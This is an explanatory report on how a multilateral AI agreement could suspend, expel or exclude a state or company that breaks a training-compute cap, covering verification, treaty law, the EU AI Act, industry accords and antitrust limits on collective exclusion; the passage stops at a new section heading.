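# Excluding or expelling a non-compliant developer from a multilateral AI agreement

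## AI agreements, their parties and the ways a party can be removed

In a multilateral AI agreement, several states accept common rules on how they and the companies on their territory develop artificial intelligence. Some proposals would limit the size of the AI systems that anyone may train. Others would have the members build advanced AI together and stop building it separately. Each member accepts such restrictions on the understanding that the others will too, so the agreement needs a way to respond when a member breaks them. One response is to remove that member, but a state may be harder to restrain outside the agreement than inside it, and the remaining members may see little point in keeping to limits that a rival no longer accepts.

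As of December 2026, no binding agreement of this kind is known to be in force for frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). Any account of removal therefore rests on draft agreements, treaty law and the record of other international organisations. These can help in designing an agreement, but they cannot prove that the design would work.

### A developer exceeds the cap

Suppose ten states sign an agreement capping the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Each state has a vote in a governing council, may buy advanced AI chips from the others, and admits inspectors to its large data centres. A company in one of the ten then trains a model using three times the permitted computing power. The ten states are the parties, because they accepted the obligations. The company is the developer, and the state with legal authority over the company and its data centres is the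 home state.

The cap can be set in terms of compute, which here means the total number of calculations used to train a system. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which some rule takes effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds. Training above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. The higher figure can serve as the cap in the ten-state case, which puts the developer's run at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took a comparable amount, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite.

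A compute threshold like this is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute each year. A cap that made sense at signing may be too high three years later. If the members then lower it, a state can be in breach without having changed its behavior.

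How the other nine should respond depends on the home state's role. In the first case, the home state stops the developer. Its regulator shuts down the run, secures the model and tells the others. The agreement has then worked more or less as intended, and the dispute is between a government and a company. In the second case, the home state cannot or will not act, perhaps because it has no law that lets it or because the company matters too much to its economy. In the third, the home state runs the project itself, through a ministry, a military laboratory or a firm it controls, so the nine have no domestic authority they could ask to intervene.

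These differences matter legally. According to the *Summary* of the same draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Scher and his co-authors work, each signatory promises not to conduct training above the limit and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. A state project breaks the first promise, while a government that knowingly ignores a developer's run breaks the second. A government that tries to stop the developer and fails is harder to classify, because it is unclear how much effort a state must make to avoid having "permitted" the run. The draft reduces this uncertainty by directing every signatory to create or empower a domestic agency that enforces the research restrictions and documents compliance, so a government without such an agency would be in breach for that reason alone.

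### Why removal depends on verification

Before the nine can remove anyone, they have to establish that the run took place, that it exceeded the cap, and who controlled the chips. This is easier if the home state has stopped the developer, because it then has good reason to hand over the records. If the government runs the project, it also controls the site, the staff and the electricity data, and it will probably deny everything. Without an independent way to check, the nine may leave a cheat in place, or they may believe a rival that wants a state gone and expel that state even though it kept the rules.

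The chance of detection also affects whether a threat of removal deters anyone. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain from a run above the cap, *L* what it would lose through removal, and *p* the probability that the others detect the run, prove it and act. The threat deters only if *pL* is greater than *G*. If removal would cost the state five times what it gains by cheating, the others must catch and punish more than one such run in five. (This assumes that the state keeps its gain even when caught, which is reasonable for a trained model, since the developer can copy it.)

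Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips. They propose locating existing chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and monitoring how their owners use them. The supply chain makes this easier because, as MIRI notes, NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

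A rough calculation relates the chip limit to the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, so a small hidden cluster is a poor way to break it. They would pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which a state must report a run, in about two weeks. The reporting rule is therefore much easier to break undetected than the cap, and a removal clause that treats both breaches alike would threaten the most severe penalty for the breach that is harder to prove.

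Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that constraints on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. But no group of rival states has yet operated such a system, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that robust monitoring could become infeasible if hardware spreads or the bottlenecks in chip production loosen.

### What happens to the breacher's membership, rights and duties

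Six terms recur in discussions of removal. The table shows how each applies to the home state in the ten-state case, assuming the agreement has no special provision that changes the result.

| Term | Meaning | Membership | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Temporary loss of some or all membership rights | Continues | The home state loses its vote, its chip purchases or both for a time | The cap and inspections still apply |
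| Expulsion | The others end a party's membership against its will | Ends | All membership rights end | The cap and inspections no longer apply |
| Withdrawal | A party ends its own membership | Ends, usually after a notice period | Rights end when membership does | The cap applies until the notice period runs out |
| Exclusion | Any denial of membership, rights or benefits | May continue or end | The nine withhold a particular benefit, such as chips | The denial alone changes nothing |
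| Re-founding | The willing members continue under a new agreement without the breacher | Continues only in the old agreement | The home state has a vote in a body that the nine have left | The old cap applies on paper; the new one does not cover the home state |
| Collapse | The remaining parties stop observing the core limits | May continue on paper | Rights have little practical value | The nine ignore the cap as well |

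Exclusion is the broadest of these and overlaps with most of the others. If the nine stop selling chips to the home state, they exclude it from a benefit, whether or not they also suspend or expel it. They can do the same to a state that never joined.

The main difficulty is in the row on expulsion. The nine want the developer to stop, but expelling its home state ends that state's treaty duty to stop it. They also lose the inspectors who could have told them whether the developer had stopped. Suspension avoids these problems, at least formally, but the state in breach remains a member and may be able to obstruct the others, depending on the voting rules.

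Collapse is an outcome, whereas the other five are things that states do. Removal can prevent collapse by showing the nine that cheating has consequences, but it can also cause it. For example, if the nine expel the home state in March, three of them might begin large training runs of their own by December because they fear the expelled state's lead, with the others preparing to follow. The agreement would then have collapsed in practice, even though the council still met and the secretariat still published its annual report.

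### Agreements that limit AI and agreements that pool it

The MIRI draft is an example of an agreement that limits AI development. It aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, by delaying such systems, possibly for decades, until developers can build them safely. The United States and China would start the agreement and bring in as many other states as possible. Only states would join, and their governments would apply the agreement to the developers under their authority. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before the next actor caught up. They use these estimates to argue for wide membership,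 but the estimates are also relevant to removal. If the nine other states in the ten-state case expel a minor AI power, they may still have a useful agreement. If they expel one of the two leaders and it goes on training, their own restraint gains them only months. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes an agreement of the pooling kind. Its author describes it as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. Members would jointly fund and oversee one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the note as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. They would also ban frontier training outside the project. The project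 is modelled on Intelsat, through which governments set up a shared satellite network in the 1960s. Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. China could join later, and the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Companies could also join as non-founding members if they bought equity and accepted the rules, but only states would vote.

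Forethought adds a status between member and outsider. A state that agrees to stop training frontier models is "in good standing" even if it never joins. It receives a share of the project's equity, cheap but restricted access to its models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A state not in good standing gets none of these benefits, and members shut it out of AI-related trade.

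The two designs differ in what the remaining members can withhold from a state they expel. The main benefit of a limiting agreement is that everyone faces less risk because the members hold back. The nine cannot withhold that benefit from an expelled state, which can then train what it likes, so they have to penalise it through chips, trade or sanctions. A pooled project produces assets that the members can withhold, such as models, computing capacity and investment returns, so removal is itself a penalty. However, a removed member may already hold some of those assets, including data centres on its own soil. Some states are also hard to do without in either design. If the nine expelled the Netherlands, for instance, they would risk losing the cooperation of the government with authority over ASML, and with it much of their control over everyone else's chips.

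### What exists in December 2026

Talks between the United States and China come closest to either design. The two governments held a first session on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After a summit in Washington that week, they announced a second session by the end of November and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times'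 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Press accounts do not make clear whether the November session took place as a separate meeting.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any of the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers the use of AI by armed forces and does not limit training. Trump's own position is hard to read. In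 the same week, he said that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of this gives either country a membership it could lose. There is no cap to exceed and no shared asset to withhold, and a government that tires of the dialogue can stop attending.

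Wider talks have not produced a limit on frontier development either. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that a United Nations conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a decision to spend two more years working on a possible accord, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on such rules, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty open for signature since 2024, sets obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not cap training, and voluntary industry accords do not bind states.

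Exclusion already happens without any agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said NVIDIA's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers were ordering few while the country tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

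## Removing a company while its home state stays in

If the home state in the ten-state case shuts down its developer's training run, the other nine have no reason to discuss expelling that state. The company loses its permission to train, while the state keeps its vote, inspectors and duties. A treaty can require each state to police the developers under its authority, or developers can make their own agreement and expel any company that breaks it. States have long experience of policing companies under treaties. Rival companies take a greater legal risk when they act together against another company, because competition law restricts that kind of cooperation even when its purpose is safety.

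### How a home state stops its own developer

The home state needs its powers in place before a breach, and the obvious tool is a licence. Under the MIRI draft, training above 10²² FLOP already needs approval, so a domestic agency could issue that approval as a licence that it can suspend or revoke. The agency would do well to license data-centre operators too, because many developers rent their chips and the operator can cut off a run even if the developer ignores an order to stop.

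If the agency learns that a run is going to pass the cap, it orders the developer to stop, the operator to end the job, and both to preserve the model and the logs. The order has to take effect at once, even if the developer appeals. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, working at half its nominal speed, completes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, so a judge who suspended the order for two weeks to read the papers would let the developer finish. The hearing has to follow soon afterwards, with compensation if the agency was wrong. Governments already work this way when they ground a type of aircraft or close a failing bank.

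The penalty has to deter the company, just as the threat of removal has to deter a state. A fine may not be enough if the trained model is worth more. Revoking the licence and either confiscating the model or supervising its deletion removes more of the company's gain, although the agency cannot be certain it has found every copy.

At some point, a home state that fails to control the company is itself in breach. International courts distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make a proper effort. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent genocide as a duty of effort, which a state breaches if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, applied similar reasoning to companies.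 A company needs a state sponsor to mine the international seabed, and the sponsor must ensure that the company obeys the rules. The Chamber advised that the sponsor is not liable for the company's violations if it has adopted laws and administrative measures reasonably appropriate to secure compliance. It added that riskier activities require more effort.

The home state would meet that standard if it had a licensing law and a properly staffed agency that issued its order as soon as it knew of the run. It would be in breach if it had no such law, or if it knew in March and did not act until June. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is also responsible for a company's conduct if it directs or controls that conduct, or later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. A government that confiscated the illegal model and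 then gave it to its armed forces would find it hard to deny that it had adopted the company's conduct.

"Reasonably appropriate" leaves a lot of room for argument. The ten states could narrow it by setting deadlines, for example a stop order within 48 hours of a notice from the inspectors and a final domestic decision within 90 days. Missing a deadline would then count as a breach by the state, whatever the reason. This rule is crude, and a government with independent courts cannot promise that a judge will finish by day 90, but the other nine states could at least agree on whether the deadline had passed. The agreement also has to cover a developer that is incorporated in one state and trains its models in another. Both states have some authority over the developer, and the one with the data centre can act faster.

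The ten states could instead let an international body license companies directly. The International Seabed Authority signs contracts with mining companies, and it may suspend or terminate a company's rights for serious, persistent and wilful violations that continue despite warnings. The state that sponsored the company remains a member. Except in emergencies, though, the Authority can't carry out the suspension or termination until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its appeals. An AI body with the same rule would have to treat nearly every case as an emergency to avoid that delay.

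### Closing a market to one company

If the home state does nothing, the other nine can still close their own markets to the company. The European Union has had this power since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their products.

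Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the company that provides a model, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may then open a dialogue in which the company offers commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Finally, it can require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but a company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. None of these steps affects the legal position of the company's home state.

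The Act has serious limits as a model for enforcing a training cap. The Commission's power concerns models on the EU market, and the Act largely leaves alone research and development before a model is released. If a developer trains an enormous model and uses it only in its own laboratory, the Commission may have nothing to withdraw. The Act also excludes systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer in the ten-state case, at 3 × 10²⁴, would fall below the threshold unless the Commission designated its model for its capabilities. The fine may also look affordable, since the maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million.

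The Commission is also usually dealing with companies based outside the EU. It can keep an American or Chinese model away from European customers, but it cannot send anyone into a data centre in Texas to stop a training run. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a recall will not reach the copies people have already downloaded. The power is only four months old, so there is little practice to judge it by.

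Closing markets to the developer would be more effective if several states did it together. If all nine other parties did so, the developer could sell only in its home market and to non-members. This would put pressure on the company, while the home state would remain a member and still have a duty to stop the run. It would have little effect on a state project that does not need customers.

### What the companies have promised

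The closest thing to an agreement among the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single-page, voluntary document. Each company promised to put controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The companies also promised to meet and establish common standards, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

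The Accord has no procedure for removing a signatory. It sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has done so. Each auditor reports to the audited company's own board, so the other five signatories might not even find out about a breach. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the signatories also left open who is qualified to carry out the assessments and what independence requires. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but she is right that two companies could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality.

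The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. Administration officials met them on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date. A signatory can now visibly miss a deadline, which was not possible in September, but the White House statement, as CNA reported it, attached no consequence to missing one.

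The pledges on embedded evaluators are similar in this respect. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of its most capable systems. His first step, described in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, was for companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access to their internal systems and training, much as if they were employees. He suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as one evaluator. Anthropic committed to this step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. These are separate promises, so there is no membership from which either company could remove the other. Published accounts of the pledges mention no penalty for shutting the evaluators out. The only sanction might be an evaluator telling the public that it had lost access, if the contract allowed it.

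A company expelled from the Accord would lose its place at some meetings and a little of its reputation. Companies expelled from other arrangements could lose more. Project Glasswing is a consortium that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Its members get a version of the model that outsiders cannot, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The same article reports an argument that the consortium could break US antitrust law. An expelled company has a stronger legal complaint when the benefit it loses is more valuable.

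### When companies may refuse to deal with a rival

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements *per se*, without considering their actual effects or the reasons for them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), in discussing cooperation between AI laboratories, explains that these include direct restraints on price and output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A company acting alone may usually choose its customers, but an agreement among rivals not to deal with somebody is a group boycott, and a court may apply either test depending on the facts.

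*Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941) is the most awkward precedent for a safety club. The Guild's members designed and made women's clothing, and they refused to sell to any shop that stocked other manufacturers' copies of their designs. The Guild sent investigators into shops, held hearings for accused retailers and fined its own members for breaking the boycott. It argued that copying was a wrong and that the boycott protected the industry. The Supreme Court held that even if copying were illegal in every state, private companies could not set up their own system of rules and punishments to suppress it. An AI club with inspectors, a tribunal and penalties would look quite similar.

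In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two securities firms in Texas, without giving the firms notice or a hearing, and refused to tell them why. The Supreme Court held that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. But Congress had given the Exchange a duty to regulate its members, and that duty might justify some collective action that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. The Exchange lost because it had not used a fair procedure. A hearing could have helped the Exchange only because a statute gave it that duty, and the signatories of the White House Accord have no such statute.

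In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Society cited safety to defend its code of ethics, which forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that if engineers competed on price, some would do cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public in this market, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Antitrust lawyers still disagree about how far this ruling goes. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one anonymous expert thought that it arguably stops agencies from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits. Another thought that the existing rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

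*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) is the case most helpful to a club. About a hundred office-supply shops owned a purchasing cooperative, and they expelled one member without notice or a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the warehouse at the same prices but no longer received a share of the profits. The Court declined to condemn the expulsion *per se*, because the shop had to show first that the cooperative had market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete. The Court also held that the lack of a hearing did not make an otherwise lawful expulsion illegal.

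In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition either by object (they are harmful by their nature) or by effect. Companies can still defend an agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove that it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and does not eliminate competition.

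The Court of Justice applied these rules to exclusion in its *International Skating Union* judgment of December 2023. The Union organised skating competitions and also decided whether anyone else could hold them. A skater who entered an unauthorised event risked a ban, in some cases for life, and two Dutch speed skaters complained. The Court upheld the finding that the rules restricted competition by object, because the Union could shut out rival events without clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria that a court could review. It also held that a legitimate aim cannot excuse a restriction by object unless the conditions of Article 101(3) are met. And it objected to the Union's practice of sending disputes to arbitrators in Switzerland, where no court could properly check whether the rules complied with EU competition law.

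Technical cooperation that starts out lawful can also become illegal. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI agreement could have the same fault if it fixed members' safeguards at a common level instead of setting a minimum.

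### Five laboratories expel a sixth

Suppose six laboratories, which together train nearly all frontier models, agree not to train above a cap. An auditor finds that one of them has exceeded the cap. The other five vote it out, stop sharing their safety tests with it, and ask the large cloud companies to stop renting it computing power.

The sixth laboratory's lawyers would probably argue first that the cap is an unlawful agreement to limit output, and that expelling a company for breaking it only enforces an illegal agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that a coordinated pause in development could count as a restriction on output. The paper examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when they find them. The scheme raises little antitrust concern if each developer pauses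 voluntarily under public pressure, but more if the developers agree with each other to pause.

Subscribers to AI services have already brought such a case, before any expulsion. On 18 September 2026 they filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Google, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The complaint treats Amodei's essay and the other executives' public support for it as an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but five laboratories that had signed a cap and voted on a breach could not defend themselves on that ground.

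The table assesses the five laboratories' possible actions separately. The assessments are based on the cases above and are not predictions of how a court would decide.

| Action | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the cap | Serious risk as a limit on output; a safety defence runs into *Professional Engineers* | May restrict competition by object, which leaves only Article 101(3) |
| Exclude the sixth from meetings | Lower risk under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* if it loses little | Lower risk if the criteria are clear and apply to everyone |
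| Withhold safety tests that it needs to sell its models | Higher risk, because it needs the tests to compete | Requires objective criteria and review by a court |
| Ask the cloud companies to cut it off | Highest risk; close to *Fashion Originators' Guild* | Probably a collective boycott and a restriction by object |
| Publish the audit and leave each cloud company to decide alone | Usually lawful if the decisions really are separate | Similar, but a dominant cloud company has further duties |

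The cloud companies would have difficulty showing that they had decided separately. Google rents out computing power and trains frontier models. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, according to aicentral. If all three dropped the sixth laboratory within a week of receiving the letter, a jury might well infer an agreement.

The five could argue that their restraint is ancillary, meaning reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. American courts tolerate such restraints. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine protects agreements to prevent catastrophic risk, Clubic reports. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have weakened their position by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have presented the work as writing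 joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. On that approach, expelling a member that refuses to follow the protocol is fairly easy to justify. Cutting off its computing power is much harder to justify, because the other five can follow the protocol whether or not the sixth has chips.

A successful plaintiff in a private US antitrust case recovers three times its losses. If the sixth laboratory proved $2 billion in lost profits, it could collect $6 billion from any one of the five, and that one could not make the other four contribute. Each of the five therefore has a reason to let someone else sign the letter.

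### Mandate, exemption, certifier or hearing

A government mandate gives the strongest protection against antitrust claims. If the home state's agency revokes the sixth laboratory's licence and orders the cloud companies to stop serving it, the five have not agreed on anything, and the cloud companies are obeying the law. US antitrust law generally lets companies petition the government together, even against a competitor, so the five would be safer writing to the regulator than to the cloud companies. Informal encouragement from officials offers less protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. Trump's signature on the Accord would probably not protect a boycott by its signatories. Crowell & Moring already see some antitrust risk in the signatories' regular meetings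 on standards.

The United States has no federal mandate of this kind. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Illinois requires safety audits. The signatories of the Accord said only that it may make sense to turn their promises into law as the technology develops.

The second remedy is an exemption by statute. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei asking the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Even a generous waiver for conversations would not let five companies expel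 a sixth. The statute would need to name expulsion as an exempt act, and preferably name the body that decides on it.

Existing statutes give companies only partial protection from antitrust liability. Holland & Knight points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can reduce triple damages to single damages if the companies notify the government. But Congress wrote it for companies that research or produce things together, so a promise not to train fits it poorly. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence for voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. But that law is for preparing for national defence and expanding supply, so the government would have to interpret it broadly to cover a limit on AI.

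The political prospects for an antitrust exemption look poor. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Almost none of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors wanted an exemption from Congress, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. The EU's competition chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

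Guidance is more likely than an exemption, but it would be weaker. US companies have lacked general guidelines on working with competitors since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the old ones. The agencies began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one when aicentral's article appeared, some time after the consultation closed in May. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department was considering updated guidance, and that Stanley Woodward, who was leading its antitrust division, had offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Companies can also ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The usual model for guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical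 threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Guidance also does not stop private plaintiffs, such as an expelled laboratory, from suing. No exemption, waiver or official guidance specific to AI safety cooperation was known to be in force in early December 2026.

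An independent certifier can work without new legislation if the developers stay out of its decisions. It would publish its criteria, test each developer, and revoke the certificate of any that failed. Cloud companies, insurers and customers would then each decide how to treat an uncertified developer. Alaga and Schuett describe a related design, in which several developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails. The agreement to pause brings back the antitrust problem, so a certifier carries less legal risk if it only issues and revokes certificates.

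The web already has a system much like this. Browser makers rely on certificate authorities, companies that vouch for the identity of websites. An industry forum writes common rules for them, but each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to trust. In June 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from the authority Entrust after a series of compliance failures, and Mozilla reached the same decision about a month later. Entrust had effectively lost its place in the system without a collective vote, and it soon sold its public certificate business to a competitor.

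Companies can abuse certification as well. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer of gas heaters alleged that a trade association had refused its seal of approval after subjective tests influenced by competitors. Gas utilities belonging to the association then refused to supply gas for the heater. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed as a boycott. The situation of the six laboratories is very similar, with AI developers in place of heater manufacturers and cloud companies in place of gas utilities. The certifier therefore needs funding and governance that the laboratories do not control. According to Crowell & Moring, California passed laws in 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. That process could help show who is qualified.

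A fair hearing is the easiest remedy to provide, but it gives the least protection on its own. The five would tell the sixth laboratory what they accuse it of, show it the evidence, let it answer before people who do not work for its competitors, and allow an appeal to a court. Since the *International Skating Union* judgment, such a hearing is close to a requirement in the EU, at least where the companies that make the rules also compete with the company they exclude. In the United States, a hearing would not make an illegal boycott legal. It might still prevent a wrongful expulsion, which matters if the evidence is a disputed estimate of how much compute the laboratory used.

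Of the four remedies, only a mandate or a carefully written exemption would clearly allow the five to have the sixth's computing power cut off, and both require government action. An agreement among companies is therefore a poor substitute for action by the home state. If that state has joined the treaty and still will not stop its developer, the other parties have to decide what to do about the state.

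## Suspending or expelling a state, and what happens to its duties

If the home state in the ten-state case will not stop its developer, expulsion is the most severe step the other nine can take inside the agreement. It is an odd penalty, because it also frees the state from the cap and ends inspections there. The nine can avoid this if the agreement treats rights and duties separately. The drafters can decide in advance which of these a state may lose if it breaches the agreement.

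### Four combinations of lost rights and continuing duties

The mildest response is to take away only the home state's vote. Its representative still sits in the council but cannot vote on the budget, the choice of chief inspector or the state's own case. The cap still applies, inspectors may visit, and the state can buy chips. One vote in ten is probably worth much less to a government than a frontier model, so this measure protects the council's decisions more than it deters violations.

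The nine could also withhold benefits while the duties continue. If they stop selling chips to the home state, its developer will struggle to build a larger cluster. But the chips it already has will keep working, and 10,000 H100s can repeat the offending run about once a week. A chip embargo therefore limits what the state can do in two years more than what it can do this month. It also leaves the state with the duties of membership and few of the benefits, which gives it a reason to withdraw.

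The home state's membership could also end while some of its duties continue. The nuclear inspection system already allows for this. North Korea left the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, in June 1994. But its inspection agreement with the Agency was based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which North Korea still belonged, so the Agency maintained that the agreement still applied. Inspectors stayed at the country's main nuclear site until the end of 2002, although a separate deal with the United States was a major reason for that. The ten states could do the same by putting the cap and the inspections in one treaty, and the council, the votes and the chip sales in another.

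Finally, the other nine members can expel the home state, which ends its rights and future duties under the agreement. It may still owe unpaid dues and compensation for the original breach, but it no longer has a duty to prevent the next training run, and the nine have to deal with it as they would with any state that never joined.

### What existing clauses allow

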